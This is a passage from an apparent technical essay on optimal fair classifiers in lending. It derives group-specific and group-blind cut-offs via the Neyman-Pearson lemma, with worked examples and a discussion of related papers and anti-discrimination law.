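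The reversal depends heavily on the definition of the fair world. Base rates there are equal by construction, so a penalty that makes predictions more equal moves them towards the fair-world labels. The mortgage data also record whether a lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it, and past discrimination can directly corrupt approval labels. If the label is repayment, discrimination may instead have lowered people's incomes and made them more likely to default. Those defaults are real even though their cause is unjust, and a bank that ignores them will lose money. There may still be good reasons to want the bank to bear that loss, but it can't be dismissed as a measurement error.

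Biased labels can also distort the disparity itself. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". In an experiment on face photographs, raising the level of label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured performance gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. Similarly, the lender's unconstrained rule has a predictive disparity of 0.031 when measured against its faulty records, which is within a limit of 0.05, but the true figure is 0.109. Demographic disparity avoids this problem because it depends only on group membership and the lender's decisions.

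## What if several limits apply at once?

A limit on a single disparity may not be enough. Equalised odds limits the gaps in the true positive rate and the false positive rate together, and a lender may have to compare many groups instead of two. Zeng and colleagues extend their theory to both situations. As long as every disparity is linear, the lemma still gives the form of the best rule immediately. With weights w_1, ..., w_K and a multiplier for each, the bank predicts 1 when

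2η_a(x) − 1 > t_1·w_1(x,a) + ... + t_K·w_K(x,a).

Having several limits makes the multipliers harder to find. With one limit, the bank could raise t from zero until the disparity fell to δ. Now each multiplier can affect every disparity, so an adjustment that meets one limit may break another. The bank also doesn't know in advance which limits will affect the classifier.

### Cut-offs for equalised odds

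Let t_1 be the multiplier for disparity of opportunity and t_2 the one for predictive disparity. Putting in the weights for group 1, and writing 2η − 1 as η − (1 − η), the bank lends when

(1 − t_1/p_{1,1})·η_1(x) > (1 + t_2/p_{1,0})·(1 − η_1(x)).

The signs are reversed in group 0, where the bank lends when

(1 + t_1/p_{0,1})·η_0(x) > (1 − t_2/p_{0,0})·(1 − η_0(x)).

The factors in front are prices. On the left is the number of errors that refusing a good borrower counts as, and on the right the number that a bad loan counts as. The cut-off for each group is the price of a bad loan divided by the sum of the two prices, which for group a is

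(1 + (2a − 1)·t_2/p_{a,0}) / (2 + (2a − 1)·(t_2/p_{a,0} − t_1/p_{a,1})).

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by p_{a,1}·p_{a,0} gives the version in the 2024 preprint's theorem on equalised odds. (The preprint's appendix omits the factor 2a − 1 from the numerator.) Setting t_2 = 0 gives the cut-off for an opportunity limit, and setting t_1 = 0 gives the cut-off for a limit on predictive disparity.

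The preprint's search range is −p_{0,1} to p_{1,1} for t_1 and −p_{1,0} to p_{0,0} for t_2. In this range no mistake has a negative weight, but at the corner where t_1 = p_{1,1} and t_2 = −p_{1,0}, both kinds of mistake about group 1 have zero weight. The formula then gives 0/0, and everyone in the group is on the threshold. The same happens to group 0 at the opposite corner.

### How the preprint finds the two multipliers

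The preprint assumes that η_a(X) has a density in each group. Its proof starts from the fact that raising either multiplier raises the cut-off for group 1 and lowers the cut-off for group 0. Both disparities therefore fall continuously.

The bank first solves two easier problems, finding the best rule under a limit on opportunity alone and the best rule under a limit on predictive disparity alone. If one of these rules also satisfies the other limit, it is optimal under both, because adding a limit can't lower the error rate. These two cases, and the case in which the unconstrained rule meets both limits, are three of the preprint's seven. In the other four, both limits bind, so each case is one combination of DO equal to δ or −δ and PD equal to δ or −δ.

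For the case where DO and PD both equal δ, the preprint proves that suitable multipliers exist. The proof pairs each value of t_2 with the t_1 that makes DO equal to δ. At t_2 = 0, PD is still above δ. When t_2 reaches the value that would be right if only PD were limited, PD is at most δ, so by continuity it equals δ somewhere in between. Both multipliers are nonnegative and the rule meets both limits exactly, so it is optimal by the lemma.

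The preprint says that the arguments for the other combinations are similar. That is true when both disparities equal −δ, but not when they have opposite signs. (The list of cases also has two misprints. The third case repeats the conditions of the first, and the fifth sets both disparities to δ, although the proof uses δ and −δ.)

### When one group is easier to predict

Suppose the bank can predict repayment much better in group 1 than in group 0. Group 1 then tends to have a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate. If the bank raises group 1's cut-off, both rates fall, which narrows the gap in true positive rates but widens the gap in false positive rates. Lowering the cut-off has the opposite effect.

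Hardt and colleagues plot each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cut-off moves from 1 down to 0. The result, called a ROC curve, runs from (0, 0), where the bank refuses everybody, to (1, 1), where it lends to everybody. Better predictions bring the curve closer to the top left corner. The bank can also reach any point between the curve and the diagonal by randomising.

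Exact equalised odds puts both groups at the same point, which must lie on or below both curves. The best such point is on whichever curve is lower there, so the group with the worse predictions limits the whole classifier. If the best point is a crossing of the two curves, one cut-off for each group is enough. Otherwise the group with the better predictions has to be at a point below its own curve, and no cut-off can put it there. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) notes that the difficulty arises when the curves do not touch or when there are more than two groups, since three curves rarely meet at one point.

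In an extreme example with invented numbers, two groups are the same size and half of each would repay. The bank can predict group 1 perfectly, so η_1 is always 0 or 1, while η_0 is uniform on [0, 1]. With a cut-off of c, group 0 has a true positive rate of 1 − c² and a false positive rate of (1 − c)². The table shows the most accurate rule under each requirement.

| Requirement | Cut-off, group 0 | TPR and FPR, group 0 | TPR and FPR, group 1 | Accuracy |
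|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1, 0 | 0.875 |
| Equal true positive rates | 1/3 | 8/9, 4/9 | 8/9, 0 | 0.833 |
| Equal false positive rates | 2/3 | 5/9, 1/9 | 1, 1/9 | 0.833 |
| Equalised odds | 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Equalised odds, one cut-off per group | 0 or 1 | 1, 1 or 0, 0 | 1, 1 or 0, 0 | 0.5 |

Each requirement alone lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but the two together lower it by 12.5. To satisfy equalised odds, the bank refuses a quarter of the people in group 1 who are certain to repay and lends to a quarter of those who are certain to default, choosing them at random.

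The lemma shows that no rule with exact equalised odds is more accurate than this one. With multipliers t_1 = p_{1,1} = 1/4 and t_2 = −p_{1,0} = −1/4, mistakes about group 1 have no weight. Each mistake about group 0, of either kind, counts as two errors, so that group's cut-off stays at 1/2. The rule therefore has the form the lemma requires, and it has no disparity of either kind. Without the lottery, a single cut-off per group can give group 1 only perfect predictions, loans for everyone or loans for no one, and group 0 can match only the last two of these.

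A small tolerance does not solve the problem. At δ = 0.1, the best randomised rule has an accuracy of 0.80, but the best rule with one cut-off per group reaches about 0.52.

According to the preprint's theorem, some rule with one cut-off per group is always optimal, with multipliers strictly inside the ranges given above. The example breaks the assumption of densities, because η_1 takes only two values, but a slight change repairs that. Let η_1 be spread evenly over the two intervals from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1. The ROC curve for group 1 is still above the one for group 0 everywhere except at the ends. The best accuracy is still 0.75 at δ = 0 and 0.80 at δ = 0.1, and no pair of cut-offs achieves either figure. (Now that the features are continuous, the bank could replace the lottery by splitting group 1 on some irrelevant detail, but the result would not be a threshold rule.)

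The proof fails because the disparities are not continuous at the corner. As t_1 and t_2 approach it, the cut-off for group 1 can tend to any value between 0 and 1, depending on the direction they come from. The preprint excludes the corner from the range it considers, but the optimum can be exactly there. Lehmann's theorem still holds, because it allows any decision on ties. To be correct in general, the theorem on equalised odds needs either a tie-breaking function, like the one the preprint uses for a single limit, or a condition that rules the corner out.

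Other treatments of the problem include randomisation. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) proves that under a class of linear conditions the optimal rule has a threshold for each group, and that randomising at the thresholds is sometimes necessary. *Attainability and Optimality* works out when a deterministic classifier can satisfy equalised odds. *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* (2024) rewrites the task as a linear programme, so a solver can handle all the limits at once without sorting them into cases.

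*Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024) describes the optimum as a correction to the unconstrained classifier. Each case gets a bias score for each limit, and a linear rule in these scores determines whether to change the ordinary decision. The lemma leads to a similar description, in which the bank reverses its ordinary decision about an applicant when the resulting reduction in disparity, weighted by t_1 and t_2, exceeds |2η − 1|, the expected number of errors that the reversal adds.

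### Does anyone benefit?

In the example, equalised odds changes no decision in group 0, where the cut-off stays at 1/2. Its only effect is that the bank makes mistakes about group 1 that it knows how to avoid. Noriega-Campero and colleagues raised this objection to equalising error rates by lottery, and it is hard to answer if one looks only at the people the bank is deciding about today.

Hardt and colleagues defend the requirement on the grounds that it gives a lender an incentive to predict the worst-served group better, since the lender can't improve its overall performance any other way. In the example, if the bank found data that raised its accuracy for group 0 from 75% to 80%, by improving both rates equally, its overall accuracy under equalised odds would also rise by 5 percentage points, because it could improve its decisions about group 1 to match. Without the requirement, the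 gain would be only 2.5 points. The defence depends on whether better data on group 0 exist and whether the bank can afford them. If not, the bank can't act on the incentive, and it turns away good borrowers in group 1 without predicting group 0 any better.

Equality of opportunity alone is less demanding. The two groups need the same true positive rate but can have different false positive rates, so each can stay on its own ROC curve. Hardt and colleagues note that randomisation is unnecessary if the curves are continuous.

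### More than two groups

Race, age band and nationality usually have more than two values. Suppose there are M groups and the bank wants perfect demographic parity. It has to satisfy M − 1 equations, each of which compares the loan rate in one of the groups 2, ..., M with the loan rate in group 1. The multiplier t_a for such an equation raises the cut-off in group a and lowers it in group 1. Define t_1 as minus the sum of the others. The cut-off in every group is then

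c_a = 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), with t_1 + t_2 + ... + t_M = 0.

Since t_a equals p_a·(2c_a − 1) and the multipliers sum to zero, the average cut-off, weighted by group size, is still 1/2. This is because under parity the bank can only raise or lower the loan rate in all groups together. At the best common rate, lending to slightly more people in every group must leave accuracy unchanged, so the gains in groups with cut-offs above 1/2 cancel the losses in groups with cut-offs below it.

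This also makes the multipliers easy to find. The bank picks a common loan rate, finds the cut-off that produces it in each group, and adjusts the rate until the weighted average of the cut-offs is 1/2. The rate is the only unknown, however many groups there are, and the preprint uses the same method to prove that a solution exists. In the next example, the chance of repaying is uniform between 0 and the maximum shown.

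| Group | Share of applicants | Highest chance of repaying | Loan rate with no limit | Cut-off at parity | Loan rate at parity | t_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 0.581 | 41.9% | 0.081 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 37.5% | 0.465 | 41.9% | −0.021 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 16.7% | 0.349 | 41.9% | −0.060 |

Approximate parity is harder because nobody knows in advance which limits will bind. Suppose the loan rates of any two groups may differ by at most δ. At δ = 0.2, group 3's loan rate starts too far below those of both other groups. Narrowing its gap with group 1 to 0.2 also brings its gap with group 2 within the limit, so only the first limit binds, and group 2 keeps its cut-off of 1/2. As δ shrinks, group 3's loan rate rises, and at δ = 0.075 it equals group 2's. For any smaller δ, the cut-off for group 2 has to fall as well. The preprint leaves the analysis of such cases to future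 work.

### Several protected attributes

People also belong to several kinds of group at once. According to the preprint, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission recognises 11 types of discrimination, most of them involving attributes with more than two values. Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways to handle this. Independent fairness compares groups on one attribute at a time, for example women with men, and then older applicants with younger ones. Intersectional fairness compares all the combinations, such as older women and younger men.

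Loan rates can be equal for each attribute and still differ greatly between subgroups. If four subgroups are the same size, and a bank lends to 60% of younger women and older men but only 20% of older women and younger men, then women and men both have a loan rate of 40%, and so do older and younger applicants. Equal rates across all subgroups, however, guarantee equal rates for each attribute.

Yang and colleagues therefore concentrate on the intersectional version. They treat each combination of attribute values as one value of a single composite attribute, which turns the problem into the one with many groups. The drawback is that five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 subgroups, many of which would have few members in any real dataset. A bank also cannot avoid choosing groups by protecting all of them, because *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* proves that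 no algorithm can be fair to every possible group except in degenerate cases.

Their main theorem covers approximate fairness, which the preprint's result for many groups does not. They compare each subgroup with the whole population instead of with a reference group, so a limit of δ allows two subgroups to differ from each other by up to 2δ. Each subgroup m has an upper and a lower limit, and its multiplier λ_m is the difference between the Lagrange multipliers for the two. When the classifier may use group membership, the result is again one cut-off per subgroup. For demographic parity with equally costly mistakes, their formula simplifies to

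1/2 + λ_m/p_m − Λ, where Λ is the sum of all the λ's.

Setting t_m = 2(λ_m − p_mΛ) turns this into the preprint's formula. These t's also sum to zero, so the weighted average cut-off is 1/2 at every disparity level, not only at exact parity.

The theorem also applies to ratios, such as a requirement that the loan rate of each subgroup be at least 80% of the overall rate. A ratio of two loan rates is not linear in f. The requirement is linear, though, because it says that

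P(Ŷ = 1 | subgroup m) − 0.8·P(Ŷ = 1) ≥ 0.

The theorem's treatment of ties is again too simple. Everyone on the threshold gets a favourable decision with an arbitrary probability α, the same for all of them. That cannot be right for equal accuracy, one of the criteria the theorem covers. In the earlier example, all of group 0 was on the threshold, and the bank had to reduce its accuracy for that group from 83% to 80%. Giving everyone in the group the same chance of a loan, whatever that chance, would reduce accuracy to 59% or less, so the probability has to depend on the applicant.

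### A limit that really is a test level

So far, the disparity level has only been analogous to a test's level. In what statisticians call Neyman-Pearson classification, which does not involve fairness, the level α is an actual cap on the false alarm rate, and the aim is to minimise the other kind of error. For the bank, the null hypothesis is that an applicant will default, and lending amounts to rejecting it. The distribution p0 describes applicants who would default, and p1 describes those who would repay. The false alarm rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get loans, the power is the share of good borrowers who get them, and the 1933 lemma applies without extension.

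*Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, by Fan, Tong and colleagues, adds a fairness limit to this problem. The bank refuses as few good borrowers as it can, subject to two conditions:

- the false positive rate over all applicants is at most α
- the true positive rates of the two groups differ by at most ε.

Fan and colleagues don't simply maximise accuracy, because a bank usually fears defaults more than missed business. One could give the two mistakes different costs, as in the cost-sensitive version of the theory, but they argue that the right costs are often hard to justify, whereas policy can guide the choice of a cap. They also warn that a fairness limit may expose a bank to more defaults. For the earlier lender with 80% of its applicants in group 1, requiring exact equality of opportunity while maximising accuracy slightly raises the share of would-be defaulters who get loans, from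 24.3% to 24.9%.

Fan and colleagues derive their optimal classifier from the generalised lemma. Let P_1 and P_0 be the shares of all applicants who would repay and default. The power is the average of f·η/P_1, the false positive rate is the average of f·(1 − η)/P_0, and the disparity of opportunity has its usual weight. With multipliers k for the cap and t for the disparity, the bank lends when

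η_a(x)/(1 − η_a(x)) > k·(P_1/P_0) / (1 − (2a − 1)·t·P_1/p_{a,1}),

as long as the denominator is positive. With t = 0 this is the original likelihood ratio test with critical value k. A positive t raises the cut-off for group 1 and lowers the one for group 0.

Suppose the same lender caps the false positive rate at 10%.

| Conditions | Cut-off, group 1 | Cut-off, group 0 | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 0 |
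|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | 0.670 | 0.670 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Cap and exact equal opportunity | 0.710 | 0.568 | 49.6% | 49.6% |

With the fairness condition, the bank makes about 59 fewer loans to good borrowers per 10,000 applicants, and because of the cap it makes no additional bad loans. Without the cap, the condition led the bank to make more bad loans, and it refused slightly fewer good borrowers than before, 27.1% instead of 27.3%.

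This pair of limits also avoids the problem with equalised odds. The cap covers both groups together, so whenever it binds, a bad loan carries a positive penalty in each group. The members of a group then can't all be exactly on the threshold, and if η has a density, one cut-off per group is always enough.

Fan and colleagues point out that every cap corresponds to some ratio of costs if one knows the population. In the example with both conditions, a cap of 10% amounts to treating a bad loan as about 2.1 times as costly as a missed good borrower. The bank could not have worked out this ratio from the cap alone, because the ratio also depends on how the chances of repaying are distributed. A cap can also mislead, because it limits the share of defaulters who get loans, not the share of loans that end in default, which is 18% in this example.

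A real bank has only a sample, and a rule that meets the cap on past data may exceed it on new applicants. Fan and colleagues set their cut-offs using order statistics, which are the values in a sample arranged by size. For the cap alone, suppose the bank has n past defaulters whom it did not use to train its model, and lends only to applicants who score higher than all of them. The false positive rate on new applicants exceeds α only if all n defaulters scored below the top fraction α of the distribution of defaulters' scores, which has probability (1 − α)^n. At α = 0.1, 29 defaulters are enough to bring this probability below 5%. The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the scores can come from any model, such as logistic regression or a neural network.

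With a fairness limit, the bank has to choose two cut-offs so that the cap and the limit on disparity both hold with high probability. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, only their classifiers guaranteed both, and a case study of credit card approvals showed the same advantage. Such guarantees make a lender cautious, especially when data are scarce. A bank that used the highest of 29 scores as its cut-off would have a false positive rate of only 3.3% on average, a third of the cap, and would turn away many good borrowers.

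## What if the classifier may not use group membership?

So far the bank could use an applicant's group in its decision, but many institutions are not allowed to. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of US colleges, which the Supreme Court has barred from using race in admissions. Such an institution may still have past records that include the group, so it can use A to design its classifier but not to apply it. The classifier is then a function f(x) of the features alone. Hou and Zhang call such a classifier group-blind, and one that also uses A group-aware.

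### The disparity of a blind rule

A blind rule treats everyone with features x alike, whichever group they belong to. Its disparity weight is therefore the average of the earlier weights w(x,1) and w(x,0), taken over the groups to which a person with features x might belong. Let η^A(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x) be the probability that such a person is in group 1. Then

Dis(f) = E[f(X)·w(X)], with w(x) = η^A(x)·w(x,1) + (1 − η^A(x))·w(x,0).

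Any disparity that was linear in f(x,a) is thus also linear in f(x). For the three standard measures, Zeng and colleagues obtain the weights

- w_DD(x) = η^A(x)/p_1 − (1 − η^A(x))/p_0
- w_DO(x) = η^A(x)·η_1(x)/p_{1,1} − (1 − η^A(x))·η_0(x)/p_{0,1}
- w_PD(x) = η^A(x)·(1 − η_1(x))/p_{1,0} − (1 − η^A(x))·(1 − η_0(x))/p_{0,0}.

Since p_0 = 1 − p_1, the first simplifies to

w_DD(x) = (η^A(x) − p_1)/(p_1p_0).

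A loan to an applicant with features x widens the gap if people with those features are more likely than the average applicant to be in group 1, and narrows it if they are less likely. If the features did not help predict group membership, η^A(x) would equal p_1 for everyone, and no blind rule could have any demographic disparity. A blind rule's disparity therefore comes from the features that help predict the group, and the rule can reduce it only by using those same features.

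Accuracy changes in the same way. The bank replaces η_a(x) with η^Y(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the chance of repaying given the features alone. The lemma then applies as before, and under a limit on demographic disparity the best blind rule predicts 1 when

η^Y(x) > 1/2 + t·(η^A(x) − p_1)/(2p_1p_0).

### A cut-off that moves with the features

The cut-off in this rule depends on η^A(x), the probability that a person with features x is in group 1, so it can differ between people in the same group. For the lender with 80% of its applicants in group 1 and 20% in group 0, a multiplier of t = 0.02 gives a cut-off of 0.45 + 0.0625·η^A(x). This is 0.45 for people whose features show they are in group 0, 0.5125 for people whose features show they are in group 1, and 1/2 where η^A(x) = 0.8, the overall share of group 1.

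The two extremes are the group-aware cut-offs for the same t. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, point out that the aware problem is a special case of the blind one, in which the features include A. Then η^A(x) is always 0 or 1, so only two cut-offs remain. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) makes the same reduction. Yang and colleagues find that, with several protected attributes, the correction to a person's cut-off is a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group.

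Under a limit on opportunity, the weight depends on ρ(x), the probability that someone with features x who would repay is in group 1. Hou and Zhang write the weight as η^Y(x)[ρ(x)/p_{1,1} − (1 − ρ(x))/p_{0,1}]. In effect, the bank infers the applicant's group and moves the cut-off further the more confident it is in that inference.

### What blindness costs

A blind rule is never more accurate than the best aware rule at the same disparity level, because a bank that may use A can always ignore it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove a stronger result for demographic parity by comparing a blind rule with an aware rule that accepts the same share of each group. The aware rule accepts the people in each group with the highest chance of a positive label, so the blind rule can match its accuracy only by making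 the same decisions.

To see how large the loss is, suppose the lender records only a credit score, which equals the applicant's chance of repaying. As before, the scores are uniform on [0, 1] in group 1 and on [0, 0.8] in group 0. Without a limit on disparity, the lender loses no accuracy by ignoring group membership, because the score contains all the information that helps predict repayment.

The bank has difficulty meeting a limit on disparity, because the score gives little information about group membership. Everyone with a score above 0.8 is in group 1, but so are 76% of the people below it, close to the overall share of 80%. The weight w_DD is 1.25 above 0.8 and only −0.24 below. At t = 0.02, the aware rule's disparity falls to 0.05, but the blind rule's cut-off falls only from 0.5 to 0.498 and its disparity is still 0.124. The blind bank needs a much larger multiplier to reach the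 same disparity.

| Disparity level | t, aware | t, blind | Added errors per 10,000, aware | Added errors per 10,000, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.496 | 0.8 | 87 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.573 | 7.5 | 354 |
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 21 | 659 |

At δ = 0.05, the best blind rule lends to applicants with scores between 0.432 and 0.8, refuses those between 0.8 and 0.858, and lends again above 0.858. It refuses an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying, because only members of group 1 have such scores, but lends to one with a 44% chance. To avoid ever preferring a lower score to a higher one, the bank would have to lend to everyone with a score above 0.2, which would add 945 errors instead of 354.

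Guessing each applicant's group and then applying the two aware cut-offs does not work either. In this example, group 1 is always the more likely group, so everyone would face a cut-off of 0.5125, and the disparity would rise slightly, to 0.128. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives similar counterexamples for numerical predictions, showing that they can be fair with respect to the guessed attribute but unfair with respect to the true one.

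The example is extreme because most lenders know more than a score. The better the features identify the group, the closer the blind bank can come to the aware rule. If the features determine the group exactly, the two optimal rules are the same.

Hou and Zhang explain why the multiplier can get so large. When the limit binds, the rule accepts only people for whom 2η^Y(x) − 1 is at least t·w(x). Averaging over the people it accepts gives |t|·δ ≤ 1, so |t| is at most 1/δ. Under a limit on opportunity, an aware bank's multiplier never exceeds 1, but a blind bank's can grow in proportion to 1/δ when the features predict the group poorly. Since t is the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed, reducing disparity by another percentage point can then lower accuracy substantially.

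They also calculated the error rates of the optimal rules in a simulation with five features and a limit on disparity of opportunity.

| Disparity level | Error rate, aware | Error rate, blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| 0.08 | 16.1% | 26.3% |

Part of this gap is unrelated to fairness, because group membership helps to predict the label in the simulation. But tightening the limit from 0.20 to 0.08 raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points for the blind rule and by 0.6 for the aware rule.

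On real data, the loss in accuracy can be negligible. Hou and Zhang trained both kinds of classifier on 48,842 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. At disparity levels from 0.04 to 0.10, both had error rates of about 15%. Limiting disparity barely raised the error rate even when the classifier could use gender, so there was little loss for a ban on using gender to increase.

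The "cost of group-blindness" in their title refers instead to the additional error from learning a blind rule from limited data. A blind bank must estimate the probability of group membership as well as the chance of repaying, and a large multiplier magnifies any mistakes in the group-membership estimate.

### Is this group membership by proxy?

Lipton and his co-authors object that methods of this kind do indirectly what they are supposed to avoid. If the features determine the group, a blind rule can reproduce any group-aware rule, and they think it should then be no less suspect legally. If the features reveal the group only partly, the rule rewards people for resembling the disadvantaged group. (They also write that if the features revealed nothing, only accepting everybody or nobody could achieve parity. In fact every blind rule would achieve it, since w_DD would be zero.)

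They simulated an employer that had always hired on work experience alone. On average, the men had more experience and the women had longer hair. A blind method trained to equalise hiring rates nearly did so by favouring long hair. It turned down several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them hired.

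They found a milder version of this in data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, 5 of the 43 students whom the blind method newly rejected were women, all with features more typical of the male applicants. The method raised the women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of the men's. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% while increasing the error rate by less than one percentage point.

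These experiments used one training method, which only approximates the best blind rule, so the method may have caused some of the results. Divol and Gaucher remove most of that doubt by proving that the optimal rule has the same defect. Their proof assumes that the features never identify anyone's group with certainty and that the classifier must satisfy exact demographic parity. If the correction both adds and removes acceptances, the optimal blind rule rejects some people whom the ordinary rule would accept and accepts others from the same group whom the ordinary rule would reject. Group-specific cut-offs never do this, because they preserve the ranking within each group.

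*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives. An admissions rule might reach parity by favouring applicants in human-computer interaction, a field that more women have historically chosen, over applicants in machine learning. The rule would then put women who apply in machine learning at a disadvantage, and could reinforce the divide it was meant to reduce.

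One reply is that leaving the rule uncorrected does not get rid of proxies. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) argues that predictive models often learn sensitive attributes indirectly, and that careful use of proxies can reduce the resulting harm. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the uncorrected rule is neutral, but it doesn't help the experienced woman who loses her job offer because of her short hair, which has no bearing on the work.

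Unlike group-specific cut-offs, a blind rule also guarantees that two people with the same features get the same treatment. Someone who thinks this matters in principle may prefer the blind rule even though its decisions are less accurate.

Another approach is to make the features less informative about the group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a way to detect and reduce the capacity of data to act as a proxy. It uses demographic data only offline, for testing and for training a model that adjusts the data. The model that makes the decisions never receives the demographic data. Adjusting the data moves η^A(x) closer to p_1, which shrinks the weights and therefore the largest demographic disparity that any rule can have. The bank may also lose information about repayment.

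Lipton and his co-authors would rather use group-specific cut-offs openly. Such cut-offs keep the order within each group, and they can be set so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses out. Policymakers can also see what the cut-offs do.

### What the law allows

US law largely rules out that solution. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider the same characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it, so cut-offs of 0.5125 for men and 0.45 for women would ordinarily be illegal. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group who sue under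 Title VII do not face a higher standard of proof than anyone else. Blind rules also carry some risk. In July 2025, the US Attorney General issued guidance warning recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria are unlawful if an institution uses them as proxies to deliberately favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. A rule that a bank designs to narrow a gap between races might fit that description, though the guidance is the government's reading of the law and does not bind the courts. Institutions are also under less pressure to narrow such gaps, since an executive order of April 2025 made enforcing disparate impact rules a low priority for federal agencies, although people can still bring private claims under Title VII. The European Union's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions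 to detect and correct bias, but does not authorise different cut-offs for different groups.

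## Can the classifier be derived without the lemma, and where does the lemma stop working?

Researchers had found the best classifier under particular fairness limits before anyone applied the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the problem, and others have since derived it in other ways. The derivations differ in their assumptions and in the disparity levels they cover.

### Exchanging one applicant for another

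The proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues uses an exchange argument. Suppose a bank has to keep a group's false positive rate fixed, and it lends to some people in the group with a 40% chance of repaying while refusing others with a 70% chance. Withdrawing ten loans of the first kind removes six expected defaulters, so the bank can make twenty loans of the second kind, which add six. The false positive rate stays the same, and the bank gains ten expected good borrowers. Any rule that passes over better applicants for worse ones in the same group can be improved by such an exchange, so the best rule has one cut-off per group. The argument is simpler for demographic parity, because the bank just lends to the applicants most likely to repay in each group until it reaches the required share.

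The proof assumes that η has a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, which excludes ties. It mainly covers exact equality, but a short remark extends it to false positive rates that may differ by δ. Threshold rules are still best in that case because the exchange leaves those rates unchanged. The table of earlier work in the 2024 preprint does not list this extension under the paper. The exchange does not show where to set the cut-offs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues searched for them numerically in data on 3,377 defendants. They estimated that, with 30% of defendants detained, cut-offs satisfying demographic parity would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%.

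### Fairness as a failure to guess the group

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, treat the bank's decisions as guesses about group membership. A loan counts as a guess that the applicant is in group 1, and a refusal as a guess that the applicant is in group 0. The average of the two error rates of these guesses is (1 − DD)/2, so a bank with no demographic disparity guesses no better than chance. The bank then minimises the cost of its lending mistakes minus λ times the cost of its wrong guesses. If it may not use group membership, it should lend when

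η^Y(x) > c + λ·(η^A(x) − c̄),

where c is the cost of a bad loan and c̄ is the corresponding cost in the guessing problem. For demographic disparity c̄ is p_1, and with c = 1/2 this is the blind rule from the previous section, with λ = t/(2p_1p_0). For the lender with 80% of its applicants in group 1, t = 0.02 corresponds to λ = 0.0625.

This derivation needs no assumption about ties and covers both exact and approximate fairness, for demographic parity and equality of opportunity. But λ is an input, so a bank that starts from a disparity level has to try different values of λ until the classifier's disparity matches that level.

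### Explicit cut-offs for exact equality

Two later papers tie the cut-offs to the fairness condition, but only for δ = 0. The 2019 paper covers equality of opportunity and the 2021 paper covers demographic parity, as the preprint's comparison table shows. The preprint's introduction swaps the two.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, prove by duality that under equality of opportunity the bank should lend when

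- 1 ≤ η_1(x)·(2 − θ/p_{1,1}) in group 1
- 1 ≤ η_0(x)·(2 + θ/p_{0,1}) in group 0,

with θ chosen to make the true positive rates equal. These are the cut-offs derived earlier, with θ in place of t. Because nothing is divided by the factor in brackets, the formula also gives the right decision when that factor is negative. The proof assumes that there are no ties and that each group includes some people with η of at least 1/2.

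*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) covers demographic parity for any number of groups, again assuming no ties, and lets the classifier refer some cases to a human. The bank fixes the share of each group that it will decide automatically, and loan rates among those cases must be equal across groups. If it refers nobody, the cut-offs reduce to the formula already given for many groups, 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), where the multipliers t_a sum to zero. Otherwise it refers the applicants in a band around each group's cut-off.

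Referring some cases to a person can offset the accuracy lost by requiring parity. If the example lender sends about 1% of each group to a loan officer, it can satisfy exact parity with an error rate no higher than the 25.75% it has with no limit on disparity and no referrals. If it refers 10%, the error rate among the remaining cases is 23.6%. An unconstrained lender that referred as many people would still have a lower error rate. Schreuder and Chzhen also warn that the overall result is fair only if the loan officer treats the hard cases fairly.

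### Flipping decisions and moving probability

Chen, Klochkov and Liu use bias scores to determine which of the unconstrained classifier's decisions to reverse. Their method covers approximate demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalised odds, with or without access to group membership. For the example lender at δ = 0.05, it produces the same classifier as the cut-offs by refusing people in group 1 with η between 0.5 and 0.5125 and lending to people in group 0 with η between 0.45 and 0.5.

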